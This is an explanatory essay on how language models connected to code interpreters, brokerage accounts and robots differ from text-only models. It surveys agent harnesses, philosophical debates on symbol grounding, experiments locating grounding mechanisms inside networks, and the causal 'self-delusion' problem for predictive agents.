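# Embodiment and grounding: how language models connected to code, markets and sensors differ from models working only on text

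## What it means to connect a language model to something

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, such as by answering a question or finishing a half-written letter. On its own, it affects the world only through the people who read its output. Developers also connect these models to code interpreters, brokerage accounts and robots, so that some of the output takes effect without anyone reading it first. A connection is a channel through which a model's output changes something outside the model and the results come back to it. Connection is related to two older topics, grounding and embodiment. Grounding is the tie between a system's words or internal states and the things they are about, and philosophers disagree over whether text alone can supply it. Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses and acts, which a model connected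 only to a brokerage account lacks.

### From predicting text to taking actions

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, break the probability of a text of $n$ tokens down into a product:

$$\Pr(\text{text})=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\Pr(x_j\mid x_{<j})$$

Here $x_j$ is the token in position $j$ and $x_{<j}$ is everything before it. The model has to estimate each factor, which is the probability of one token given the tokens before it. During training, a program gives the model the beginning of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is much smaller for a probability of 0.5 than for 0.01. The program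 then adjusts the model's weights, the (often billions of) numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the penalty a little smaller, and repeats the process with more text. After enough training, the model gives "the cat sat" a much higher probability than "sat cat the". Developers usually then train the model further on sample conversations and on people's preferences, so that it answers a request instead of adding more requests like it.

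When a language model runs, it computes probabilities for the next token, one token is picked, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The model outputs only tokens. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of those tokens into actions and returns the results to the model.

That is the common core of a word whose edges are still loose. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) observes that the name has spread without bringing a single definition along. *Harness Engineering* (2026) takes the broad view, on which an agent is a model plus a harness and the harness is everything except the model. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions:

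- a loop in which each step depends on what the last one returned;
- an interface through which the model can alter something outside itself (reading alone does not count);
- some selection, by content, of what goes into the model's input;
- at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates, such as a cap on the number of actions.

An editor feature that suggests the next line of code fails this test because it does not form a feedback loop or change any files. Macedo's conditions do not require the model to learn anything.

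The loop in the first condition is the agent loop, in which a model repeatedly reads an observation, chooses an action and reads the result. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the inputs each one takes, a note on the current folder, and the user's message. The model continues that prompt. If the continuation is a message to the user, the loop stops. Otherwise it is a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs, for example the tool "shell" with a command that prints a file. The harness recognises the format, runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. Bolin counts everything from the user's message to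 the final reply as one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls.

In this design the model keeps nothing between passes, so the harness has to send the earlier steps again each time, and the prompt grows. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens for input and output together, so the harness must at some point replace the history with a shorter version.

The results sent back to the model don't have to be words. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists terminal output, screenshots and the replies of other programs among the things a harness converts into input. If the model accepts images, a camera frame can go into the prompt next to the text.

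### One request, four ways

Suppose a box holds seven one-ounce silver bars, and its owner asks a model to bring the total to ten ounces.

A model with no tools replies that the owner needs three more bars, and its turn ends there. The silver moves only if the owner takes the advice. If the owner has miscounted, nothing in the exchange would reveal it.

With a code tool, the model's first continuation is a short program that opens the owner's inventory file, adds up the weights and subtracts the total from ten. The harness runs the program and appends its output. This may be the number 3, or an error message if the file has a different name, in which case the model can write a corrected program in the next pass. The arithmetic on the file's contents is exact, but the answer is only as accurate about the box as the file is.

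With a brokerage tool, the continuation is a market order for three ounces of silver, an instruction to buy at once at the best price on offer. The harness passes the order to the broker and adds a confirmation with the quantity and price to the prompt. That price may differ from the one the model had when it wrote the order, because other people kept trading. The owner now has less money and a claim to three ounces, but the box still holds seven.

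When a language model is connected to a robot arm, its prompt includes a camera frame showing the box and a tray of spare bars. The model responds with a command such as Pick_Up[Apple], an example from *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025), though here the object would be a bar. Control software translates the command into motion, and the camera returns a new frame. The gripper may be hiding the bar from the camera, or the bar may be on the floor. The loop repeats until the box contains ten bars or the model wrongly reports in a final message that it does.

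The model emits tokens in all four cases, which differ in what receives those tokens. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the output into text for a reader, which leaves the environment unchanged, and actions, usually placed between special markers, which fetch information or change the environment. This division is sensible for building a harness but too sharp as an account of effects, because advice can also move silver if the owner acts on it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) allows for this by describing mediated environments, where a person has to interpret the output and act on it before anything happens. It contrasts a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes them.

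### Training data, channels and weights

The claim that a model "learns from the market" can mean that its training data contained price histories, that it has live prices in its prompt and an account to trade with, or that training updates its weights based on the profits and losses from its trades. Each of these can be true without the other two, and failing to distinguish them causes a good deal of confusion about connected models.

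A model's training data does not determine what the model is connected to. A model trained on every trading manual in print may still have no way to place an order. A developer can also connect a robot arm to a model whose training contained no robotics, though there is little reason to expect the model to control it well. Some training data does consist of actions. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of vision-language-action models, which learn from recorded sequences of robot movements. But training on these recordings does not by itself connect a model to a robot.

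Channels are part of the harness, so a developer can add or remove one without changing the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same model may need very different oversight depending on its tools and where it operates.

A model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in service. A result that comes back during a task enters the prompt and can change what the model does next, but it is lost once the prompt is gone. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes how an agent that works out a hard customer request today has to start from scratch when the same request arrives tomorrow. The paper lists reasons developers accept this, including the cost of training, the risk that new training erases old abilities, and the need to repeat safety checks after every update. In its proposed remedy, the model writes a short rule after each task, of the form "when this,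 then that", into an outside store that it can search on later tasks. Whether this counts as learning depends partly on how the word is defined, because the system's behavior changes but the model's weights do not.

Getting results into the weights takes more training. For the results of actions, this is usually reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a score, and is updated to make high-scoring actions more likely. In the standard notation, the environment is in state $s_t$ at step $t$, the model takes action $a_t$, the environment moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, and a number $r_t$, the reward, rates the step. The model's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. Training searches for weights that maximize the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, commonly a little below one, makes later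 rewards count for less. Zhang and colleagues present REINFORCE, one of the oldest methods, which raises the probability of the actions in runs whose reward beats a baseline and lowers the probability of the actions in other runs. When people or another model only rate a model's answers, the process has a single step, with one prompt, one answer and one score. *AdaStep* (2026) addresses longer tasks in which the reward is zero at every step before the last, and one at the last step only if the model succeeds. The training method then has to work out which of the many actions deserved the credit.

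Reinforcement learning mostly happens before release, often in a simulator, a program that imitates an environment so that actions have no effect outside it. It can also use data from people using the released model. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its coding model. The company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new version for regressions and deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours, so the model still does not change during a conversation. According to Cursor, most other providers train on static datasets or paid labelling and release a new model every few months.

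Some researchers are trying other ways to let a model's fixed weights change. Many released models store their weights in rounded form. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) confines new knowledge to weight changes too small to alter the rounded values, so rounding the weights again reproduces the released file exactly.

### Six questions about a connection

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel sort environments into simulated, mediated and physical ones. The silver order doesn't fit neatly into any of these, since no person has to carry it out, no physical object moves when it executes, and the money is real. They suggest that speed and reversibility might need to be added to the scheme. Connections differ mainly in what the model can observe, how soon the result arrives, how noisy the result is, whether the environment reacts to the model, whether anyone can undo the action, and who bears the consequences.

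The model can almost always observe only part of the environment's state. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a text adventure in which the model goes south and observes that a garden lies ahead, while the full state of the game world stays hidden. The observation $o_t$ depends on the state $s_t$ but does not contain all of it. Some of the missing information is lost in the environment, as when a gripper blocks the camera. The rest is lost in the harness, which can cut a long error message or shrink an image before passing it to the model.

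"How soon" covers two delays. The first is latency, the time from an observation to the action it prompts, which matters when the situation can change before the model acts. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) concerns agents in commercial video games that do not pause while the agent computes its next action. A silver price can also change during that time, and a bar sliding off a tray keeps moving. Latency matters less for an inventory file, which normally stays the same until the model acts.

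Outcome delay is the time from an action to the result that shows whether it was right. The broker's confirmation may take a second, but it only shows that the purchase went through. Whether the purchase was a good one depends on the price of silver when the owner sells, which could be years away. A faster model reduces latency but doesn't shorten that wait. Outcome delay also depends on the length of the task. Jackson and colleagues report that their coding model gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, and they expect reactions to become rarer as agents take on longer jobs.

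Noise is the part of a result that does not depend on how good the action was. The more noise there is, the more the results would vary if the same action were repeated from the same starting point. Arithmetic on an unchanged file gives the same result every time. If silver falls the day after someone buys it, the decision may have been poor or the buyer unlucky, and nobody can repeat the day to find out. Noise is different from a partial view, because a camera with a sharp image can still be pointed the wrong way.

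Every environment changes when something acts on it, so the question about reaction is only whether other parties adjust to what the model does. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) describes settings with several agents, where each agent's decision affects the outcome for all the others. In a market, an order for three ounces will hardly affect the price, but an order for three million would use up the cheapest offers and push the price up. Other traders might also begin to anticipate the next order. Past records then become a weaker guide, because they come from a market in which the model was not trading.

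*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of action by how far they can be undone. Someone can restore the earlier state after a reversible action, but can only partly make up for a compensable one. Irreversible actions allow neither.

The connection also affects whom a model's mistakes harm. Bad advice harms the person who follows it. A faulty program harms the owner of the files, a bad order harms the account holder, and a swinging robot arm harms whoever is standing nearby, who may never have agreed to the risk. None of these mistakes harms the model. If the account holder loses money, the loss changes the model's later behaviour only when somebody puts it into a prompt, a memory store or a training score.

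## Whether text alone can tie words to things

A language model with no tools can explain what silver is, what affects its price and why people keep bars of it. It learned this from text people wrote. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree over whether the word "silver" in such a model is about the metal or only about other words. The answer affects what a camera or a code interpreter could add to the model.

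### The dictionary and the octopus

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, gave the difficulty its name. Harnad was considering programs that rearrange symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. Such a program may print "silver is a metal", but the sentence seems to mean something only because a person reads it. Harnad asked how the meaning could belong to the program itself, and compared the program to someone learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up one string of characters, finds a definition made of other strings, looks those up, and finds only more strings.

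Harnad argued that people escape this circle because they learned some words by seeing and handling things. He proposed a hybrid machine that would store images of what reaches its sensors and pick out the shared features that distinguish members of a category, such as horses, from everything else. The names of those categories would form a base vocabulary, and the machine could learn other words from definitions, just as someone who already knows horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a sentence.

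Language models learn from text instead of following hand-written rules. They turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training adjusts the vectors until words that occur in similar contexts have similar numbers, so "silver" ends up near "gold". Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that this does not answer Harnad's question. Relating the vector for "silver" to other vectors doesn't connect it to the metal any more than a dictionary definition does.

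The best-known argument that text can't be enough comes from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who published it in 2020. Two English speakers live stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. The argument behind the story runs roughly like this:

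1. Meaning is a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it.
2. A system that learns from text alone receives only the expressions.
3. A learner can't recover the intentions from the expressions alone, because it needs some way to guess at an intention and test the guess.
4. So the system doesn't learn meaning, and sooner or later its use of language will diverge from that of speakers who did.

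Bender and Koller end by predicting that the octopus would fail when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult, but Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models already gave plausible replies to such questions in 2023. In their retelling, the islanders may never notice the switch. Bender and Koller said only that the system would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", so no particular success refutes them, but their claim predicts little because nobody has specified the test.

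The remaining claim is that a learner cannot recover intentions from text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises a related formal result by Merrill and colleagues. A learner can emulate meaning from the assertions in a text if the language is transparent in a strong technical sense. If the same expression can take different values in different contexts, as "here" and "it" do, emulation can become uncomputable. This is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out a learner that is right most of the time.

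### Answers to the octopus

Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in language processing in 2022, and about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises a review of the debate by Mitchell and Krakauer, who also describe the field as split.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word's meaning lies mostly in how its concept relates to other concepts, a view known as conceptual role theory. They deny that meaning depends on contact with the things words refer to. Many words, such as "wit" and "perpetual motion machine", mean something without referring to any object. Reference doesn't fix the meaning of concrete words either. Most people picture a postage stamp as a small piece of paper, yet they would accept one made of clear glass,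 one larger than a house for very large packages, or a pheromone that intelligent ants put on their letters. No one has considered all these possible stamps in advance, but they all have the same role. Someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. On this view, a person who has the right relations between concepts can work out what a word refers to.

Text is more useful for learning meaning than it looks, because human concepts produced it. A learner can try to work back from the text to those concepts, much as astronomers can work back from the moon's movements to gravity. On this view, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like but has other parts of the meaning of "coconut". Piantadosi and Hill compare it to people who didn't yet know that water is H$_2$O, but for whom the word "water" still had meaning.

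The problem with a pure version of this view is that many different networks of concepts are equally coherent. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that for one of them to be the right network for our world, something must link at least part of it to the world more directly. Piantadosi and Hill don't hold the pure version, because they treat reference as an optional part of a word's role, relevant to only some concepts.

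Coelho Mollo and Millière think that reference matters and that a model trained on text can have it. They separate five things that people call grounding. A word can connect to a thing in the world, to sensory or motor representations in the same mind, to other words, to a conversation partner's understanding, or to a store of facts. Only the connection to the world breaks the dictionary learner's circle, since all the others link one representation to another. Harnad's remedy also fails by this standard, because linking "horse" to a stored image of a horse helps only if something already makes the image about horses.

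The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for reference. An internal state must carry information about the thing through a causal chain, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Smoke carries information about fire, but nothing selected it to do so, and it can't misrepresent anything. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges because evolution kept neurons that did. If one of them fires when no edge is there, it misrepresents what is there, and a theory of representation has to allow for such errors.

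Models get their information second-hand, from people who saw things and wrote about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that people learn about quarks and ancient cities this way too, though they grant that a model's complete dependence on others is a substantial difference. For selection, they point mainly to fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. When that training rewards accurate answers, it preserves the internal states that produce them, and whether an answer is accurate depends on the world. They suggest more tentatively that text prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where a model predicts legal moves better if it keeps track of the board. Researchers have found that such models encode board positions internally and that these encodings affect the moves they predict.

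One weakness here is that raters reward answers that look accurate to them, which may be wrong when the rater doesn't know the subject. The conditions also seem easy to meet. An engineer chooses a thermostat's sensor because it carries information about temperature, so the thermostat may represent temperature too. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this because they explicitly say that a state can have content in a system with no mind or understanding. Others accept their framing of the question but doubt their answer. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

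Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to separate reference from sensory input. They imagine an implant that records everything millions of people perceive and do from birth, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would link the word "dog" to sights, sounds and movements in great detail. But it would have learned only to continue records of other people's lives, as a language model learns to continue their texts.

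In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) asks whether a being that has never been able to sense could think. If thought requires senses and language models have none, they don't think. Chalmers rejects the requirement by describing a "pure thinker", a being with no senses and no mental imagery. It could judge that one plus one is two, prove that there are infinitely many primes, and think about itself, about causes, and about unknown quantities that obey some law. Such a being is conceivable, and Chalmers finds nothing in current cognitive science that rules it out. He calls his arguments "far from conclusive", and they won't persuade readers who suspect that thought depends on the body in ways nobody has yet discovered.

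A being that also exchanges text can come to think about Barack Obama from enough sentences about him, because the use of his name traces back to him. People who never met the mathematician Peano refer to him in the same way. The being still cannot fully master sensory concepts. It could use "red" knowledgeably, but only as someone who has never seen colour does.

### Borrowed grounding

Most people in this dispute agree that a model trained on text is tied to the world through the people who wrote that text. They disagree about whether this tie counts as the model's own.

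Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, say it doesn't. They diagram the routes by which a question can lead to a claim about the world. A person can consult texts and interpret them, but can also go and look. The looking is an arrow in the diagram, $x: H \to W$, from human situations $H$ to the world $W$. On the model's route, a person writes a prompt, the model produces tokens and a person reads them as a claim, with no such arrow anywhere. For a person in situation $h$, they call the model's answer sound if

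$$P_{\text{AI}}(h)\subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

The condition requires that readers take from the output only what a well-informed person could have drawn from reliable sources. When the output meets it, the model is benefiting from other people's observations of the world. The model has no contact of its own with the world to check against when the output fails. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models circumvent the grounding problem instead of solving it. In reply to Piantadosi and Hill, they argue that human conceptual roles themselves depend on experience and social practice, and that text contains only traces of those roles.

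The formalism doesn't establish the conclusion. Floridi and colleagues drew the model's route without an arrow to the world, and they give their reasons in prose. They argue that a camera wouldn't supply the arrow because an image file is a representation people made with a device, so a model that links "cup" to pixels has linked two representations. But a retina also delivers signals rather than the cup itself. Floridi and colleagues reply that people have experience while models only process representations, so the dispute is as much about consciousness as about words. They leave open whether a rich enough coupling of sensors and movement could one day count as grounding.

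Harnad responded in the same month, December 2025, in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*. He agrees that models lack grounding but objects that the experience arrow covers receiving inputs and leaves out acting on things. He distinguishes two forms of the Turing test. A machine passes T2 if nobody can tell it from a person by its words, and a robot passes T3 if nobody can tell it from a person by its words or by what it does with things. Harnad holds that grounding requires the capacity to pass T3. A learner grounds a category by trial and error, doing the wrong thing with some objects until it detects the features that distinguish the category's members.

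Not every word has to be tied directly to things. Studies of dictionaries found that about a thousand words, mostly ones children learn early, may be enough to define all the rest. A person who has learned those words from direct experience can learn the others from definitions, even ones written by a language model, since only the learner has to be grounded. The model itself has no set of words learned this way, and Harnad considers its reliance on a superhuman amount of text to be cheating on the Turing test.

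The thousand-word figure makes Harnad's position unusually concrete, but why the standard should be as high as T3 is less clear. A robot that had learned fifty categories by handling things would seem to have grounded fifty words, even if it could never pass for a person.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, keep Harnad's demand for corrective feedback but do not require a body. They consider symbols grounded when they have consistent, causal values based on things outside the symbols. They take intelligence to consist of motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. In their view, language models show that prediction needs no grounding, but the other three do need it, because a pure predictor has no reason to prefer one outcome to another, and an agent learns causes by acting and seeing what changes. The environment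 only has to follow consistent rules, so it can be digital. Their example is a language model on a server that keeps notes in files, writes its own tools and has to earn a sum of money by a deadline. It sells code fixes and data processing, and does more of whatever pays best. A cooperative human transfers the money and gets the model past websites' bot checks.

The conclusion depends heavily on the definition of intelligence. Anyone who included physical know-how in that definition would reach the opposite conclusion, but Ma and Narayanan simply deny that it belongs. They concede that artificial intelligence will probably come first from embodied systems, because building a rich enough digital world is hard.

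### What text leaves out

If text lacks something that the senses supply, models should match people less well on how things look, feel and move. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared models' knowledge of concepts with people's. The models came close to people on emotion, salience and mental visualisation but differed clearly on sensorimotor features. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) summarises this finding using the Glasgow and Lancaster norms, two large collections of people's word ratings. Models agreed strongly with people on the non-sensorimotor scales and less on the sensory and motor ones.

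GPT-4, one of the models that had learned from images as well as text, was closer to people, but the 2023 study found signs that the benefit may not grow in proportion to the amount of sensory input. It also raised the possibility that partial access to the senses is enough for human-like concepts. GPT-4 differed from earlier models in much more than its access to images, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of vision. In a cleaner comparison that Chalmers mentions, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without vision on standardised exams, and the scores were the same or nearly so. Those exams mostly tested knowledge that people write down, so a text-only model should do well on them.

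The gap extends beyond sensory words. *The Grounding Gap* repeated two cognitive science experiments, in which participants list the properties of a concept, on 21 models. Even for abstract concepts, the models' answers drew on experience differently from people's, by a large and consistent margin. The researchers also examined two of Google's Gemma 3 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into separate features, and found some features related to the senses, inner states and social life. The models therefore have at least some of the relevant structure.

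Like text-only models, people born blind can learn about the appearance of animals from language. Xie and Alanwar report that what blind people learn this way agrees with sighted people's knowledge on most dimensions but diverges on colour. They compare a word to an index into a table that a community shares. In this analogy, text contains the indices and the relations among them, while each person's senses supply the content of the entries.

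A learner can infer a surprising amount from the relations between words, even about colour. In an experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 some colour names with the numerical codes that screens use, and it did well when asked for the codes of names it hadn't been shown. But a learner can learn from text that orange lies between red and yellow and still judge poorly how people experience orange.

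More studies of this kind can settle which human judgements a learner can reproduce from text and whether images help, but not whether the learner means anything by its words. Piantadosi and Hill could take a low sensory score to mean that a concept is missing one part but is otherwise sound. Harnad wouldn't be persuaded by even a perfect score, because a good enough imitation would also get one.

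### Finding the link inside a network

Other researchers have looked directly for the tie between words and things. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, started from transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on the surroundings such as "takes book from mother". They gave every word two unrelated token numbers, one for the notes and one for speech, so nothing in the input indicated that "book" in a note and "book" in speech were related. They trained small networks from scratch to predict the next token.

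The test used 100 common nouns. A note mentioned, say, someone asking for a new book, and the speech that followed broke off after "I love this". The researchers measured how probable the network made the spoken word "book", then swapped other nouns into the note and measured again. For a word $v$, the gain from the matching note is

$$G(v)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(v_{\text{speech}}\mid c,\,v_{\text{note}})}{P(v_{\text{speech}}\mid c,\,u_{\text{note}})}\right]$$

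where $c$ is the rest of the context, $u$ is one of the other 99 nouns, and the average runs over ten contexts and all the substitutes. A positive value means that the matching note helped.

It did help in Transformers, the design behind most current language models, and in Mamba-2, a newer design. It hardly helped in LSTMs, an older design that compresses everything it has read into one running summary. The networks might only have memorised which tokens turn up together, so Wu and colleagues checked how well co-occurrence explained the gain. In the Transformers and Mamba-2, co-occurrence explained a growing share of the gain early in training and a shrinking share later, while the gain kept rising.

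Wu and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible. A Transformer contains attention heads, components that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. In a 12-layer network, a few heads around the seventh and eighth layers carried information from the noun in the note to the position just before the spoken word. When the researchers switched these heads off by setting their output to zero, the network's surprisal, the logarithmic penalty that training reduces, rose from 4.77 to 5.62. If the logarithms are natural, the right word's probability typically fell to a little under half its earlier value. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left surprisal at 4.76.

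A second version used photographs instead of the notes. A vision network trained only on images encoded each photograph, and for the mismatched cases an image generator painted over the object in question. The effect was smaller but followed the same pattern. Surprisal rose from 7.69 to 8.96 with the relevant heads turned off, and to 8.11 with random heads turned off.

The photographs matter because in the transcripts someone had typed both versions of "book". Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the transcript experiments can be read as a study of symbol binding, or how a network joins symbols to each other. Together, the interventions are good evidence that particular parts of a network carry information from the surroundings to the matching word, though no one trained the network to do this. Floridi and colleagues, who discuss an earlier version of the study, accept that the mechanism exists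 but call it a more layered form of circumvention because pixels are still representations, so switching off more heads won't resolve the disagreement.

### Matching words to pictures without labels

The objection that many networks of concepts are equally coherent can be partly tested. Researchers can measure how similar each word's vector is to every other word's, do the same for pictures, and have a program find the pairing of words with pictures that makes the two sets of similarities agree best. The program is not told which word goes with which picture. If the relations in text fitted any world equally well, the pairing would be no more accurate than chance.

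Ramidi and Scharp (2026) review work of this kind in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. Schnaus and colleagues matched ten categories this way with up to 100% accuracy, in a case small enough to try every possible pairing. They also built a classifier that, without ever seeing a labelled picture, correctly named 51.1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten categories, where guessing gets 10%. Aho and colleagues gave a simulated learner some known pairs of words and pictures, then had it match two new words to two new pictures. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known pairs and about 90% with 83, where guessing would be right half the time.

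The relations between words in text narrow down what the words could refer to. Ramidi and Scharp think this undermines the octopus argument, and to some extent it does. An octopus that received a crate of unlabelled photographs might work out which signals went with the coconuts, but it would still need the photographs to do so.

Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola propose the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Ramidi and Scharp agree that the networks share structure but reject the metaphysical interpretation. Although dragons don't exist, "dragon" occupies nearly the same place among English words as its counterpart does among Portuguese words, and pictures of dragons sit near pictures of serpents. The shared structure may also come from the people who wrote the texts and took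 the photographs, or from the algorithms that produce the vectors. Data that no person selected would help distinguish these explanations.

### What a camera or a code interpreter would add

Whether reference through other people is real reference, and whether grounding requires experience or a body, depend on what one takes meaning to be. The answers still matter in practice because they have different implications for what a model gains from being connected to code, markets or sensors. Most of these authors discuss cameras and robots more than code, so several entries in the last column are inferences from their arguments.

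| Position | Adding a camera | Adding a code interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Piantadosi and Hill | Enriches concepts that already have meaning | Enriches them too, with links between actions and results |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Does nothing by itself; training must select internal states for tracking what the camera shows | The same, for what programs return |
| Chalmers | Could complete concepts such as red, if the model has sensory experience | Leaves the gaps in sensory concepts as they were |
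| Floridi and colleagues | Supplies more content, and no grounding | The same |
| Harnad | Falls short without the capacity to act on what the camera shows | Gives no grounding, because the model handles nothing |
| Ma and Narayanan | Is optional | Can supply grounding, if the model acts and gets consistent results |

The code interpreter is a difficult case for Floridi and colleagues, who define content as text that people wrote but also count the output of tools as content. When a program adds up the weights in an inventory file and prints 3, nobody wrote that 3. Floridi and colleagues could answer that a person wrote the file, but that answer doesn't work for a command that returns the free space on a disk, because that number depends on the state of a physical object that no one has described.

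A camera also adds little if the model ignores its images. Xie and Alanwar gave six vision-language models images and text that conflicted, and varied how reliable each source was. An ideal observer would shift weight towards the more reliable source by a calculable amount. The models shifted in the right direction but only by 11 to 82% of that amount, and many answers copied the text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think it matters whether a model is trained with a tool or only attached to one. A language model that passes commands to a robot's controller gains no new ability to refer to things just because the robot moves. Newer robot models are better candidates for gaining this ability, because their training selects internal states that help them choose successful actions. By the same reasoning, connecting a code interpreter to a model whose weights are fixed would not change what its internal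 states refer to, but training the model on whether its programs work could.

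## Learning from records and learning from one's own actions

Text contains many records of human actions, such as trades, repairs, laboratory experiments and bug fixes. A language model can learn from millions of them before anyone connects it to a tool. What it can learn from them is partly a mathematical question, separate from the dispute about meaning. Seeing that someone did something is different evidence from doing it oneself, and a model that confuses the two makes predictable mistakes.

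### Seeing and doing

A barometer needle usually falls before a storm, so a low reading is a reason to expect rain, but pushing the needle down by hand is not. Let $X$ be a low reading and $Y$ be rain. $P(Y\mid X)$ is the probability of rain when the reading is low. $P(Y\mid do(X))$ is the probability of rain when somebody sets the reading to low, whatever the weather. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

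The two probabilities differ because air pressure affects both the needle and the weather. A variable that affects both an action and its outcome is a confounder. If $Z$ is the only one,

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_z P(Y\mid X,z)\,P(z\mid X)$$

$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_z P(Y\mid X,z)\,P(z)$$

Only the last factor changes. A low reading is evidence of low pressure, but pushing the needle says nothing about the pressure.

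Training on text teaches a model to estimate probabilities of the first kind. These are right for predicting what other people wrote, but they can be the wrong kind once the model's own output becomes part of the text. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who has been told where the prize is opens that box. A model then trains on many recordings that include which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert was told.

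The model's predictions are correct. It gives each box a probability of 0.5 before the expert opens one. Once the expert opens box 1, it gives a probability of 1 to the prize being there, because the expert knew where the prize was.

Now the model has to open a box itself. It samples from its prediction of what the expert would do, which amounts to tossing a coin, and gets box 1. That choice enters its input like any other event. Writing $\theta$ for the box with the prize and $a$ for the box the model picks, Bayes' rule gives

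$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+0\times\frac12}=1$$

The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, and it would have been just as certain if the coin had landed the other way. But the model received no tip, so its choice carries no information about the prize. The correct value is $P(\theta=1\mid do(a=1))=P(\theta=1)=\frac12$. Ortega and colleagues call the error a self-delusion.

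The recordings don't determine which calculation is right. If someone had waited for the expert to choose and then put the prize in that box, the recordings would be identical, but the model's certainty would be justified. To work out the effect of an action, the model needs information about what causes what.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a stock trader with private information who buys before the stock rises and sells before it falls, so every recorded trade makes money. A model trained on this record predicts a profit from any order it places, although half of its orders will lose money because it lacks the trader's information. A larger model or a longer record wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the trader as well as anyone could without that information. The same thing can happen in conversation,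 where a model that is unsure who wrote a paper may guess "Maxwell" and then continue as if the person who wrote that name had looked it up.

The error shrinks when the model can observe what the expert knew. If the boxes had glass lids, the model would learn to open the one with the prize. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible in many practical domains.

### How feedback repairs the mistake

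Once the model opens the box, it gets real evidence. The correct update after seeing the contents $o$ is

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The deluded version has an extra factor, $P(a\mid\theta)$, which counts the choice itself as evidence. If box 1 contains a frog, the correct update puts the prize in box 2. The deluded model gave a frog in box 1 zero probability, so Bayes' rule gives it no answer.

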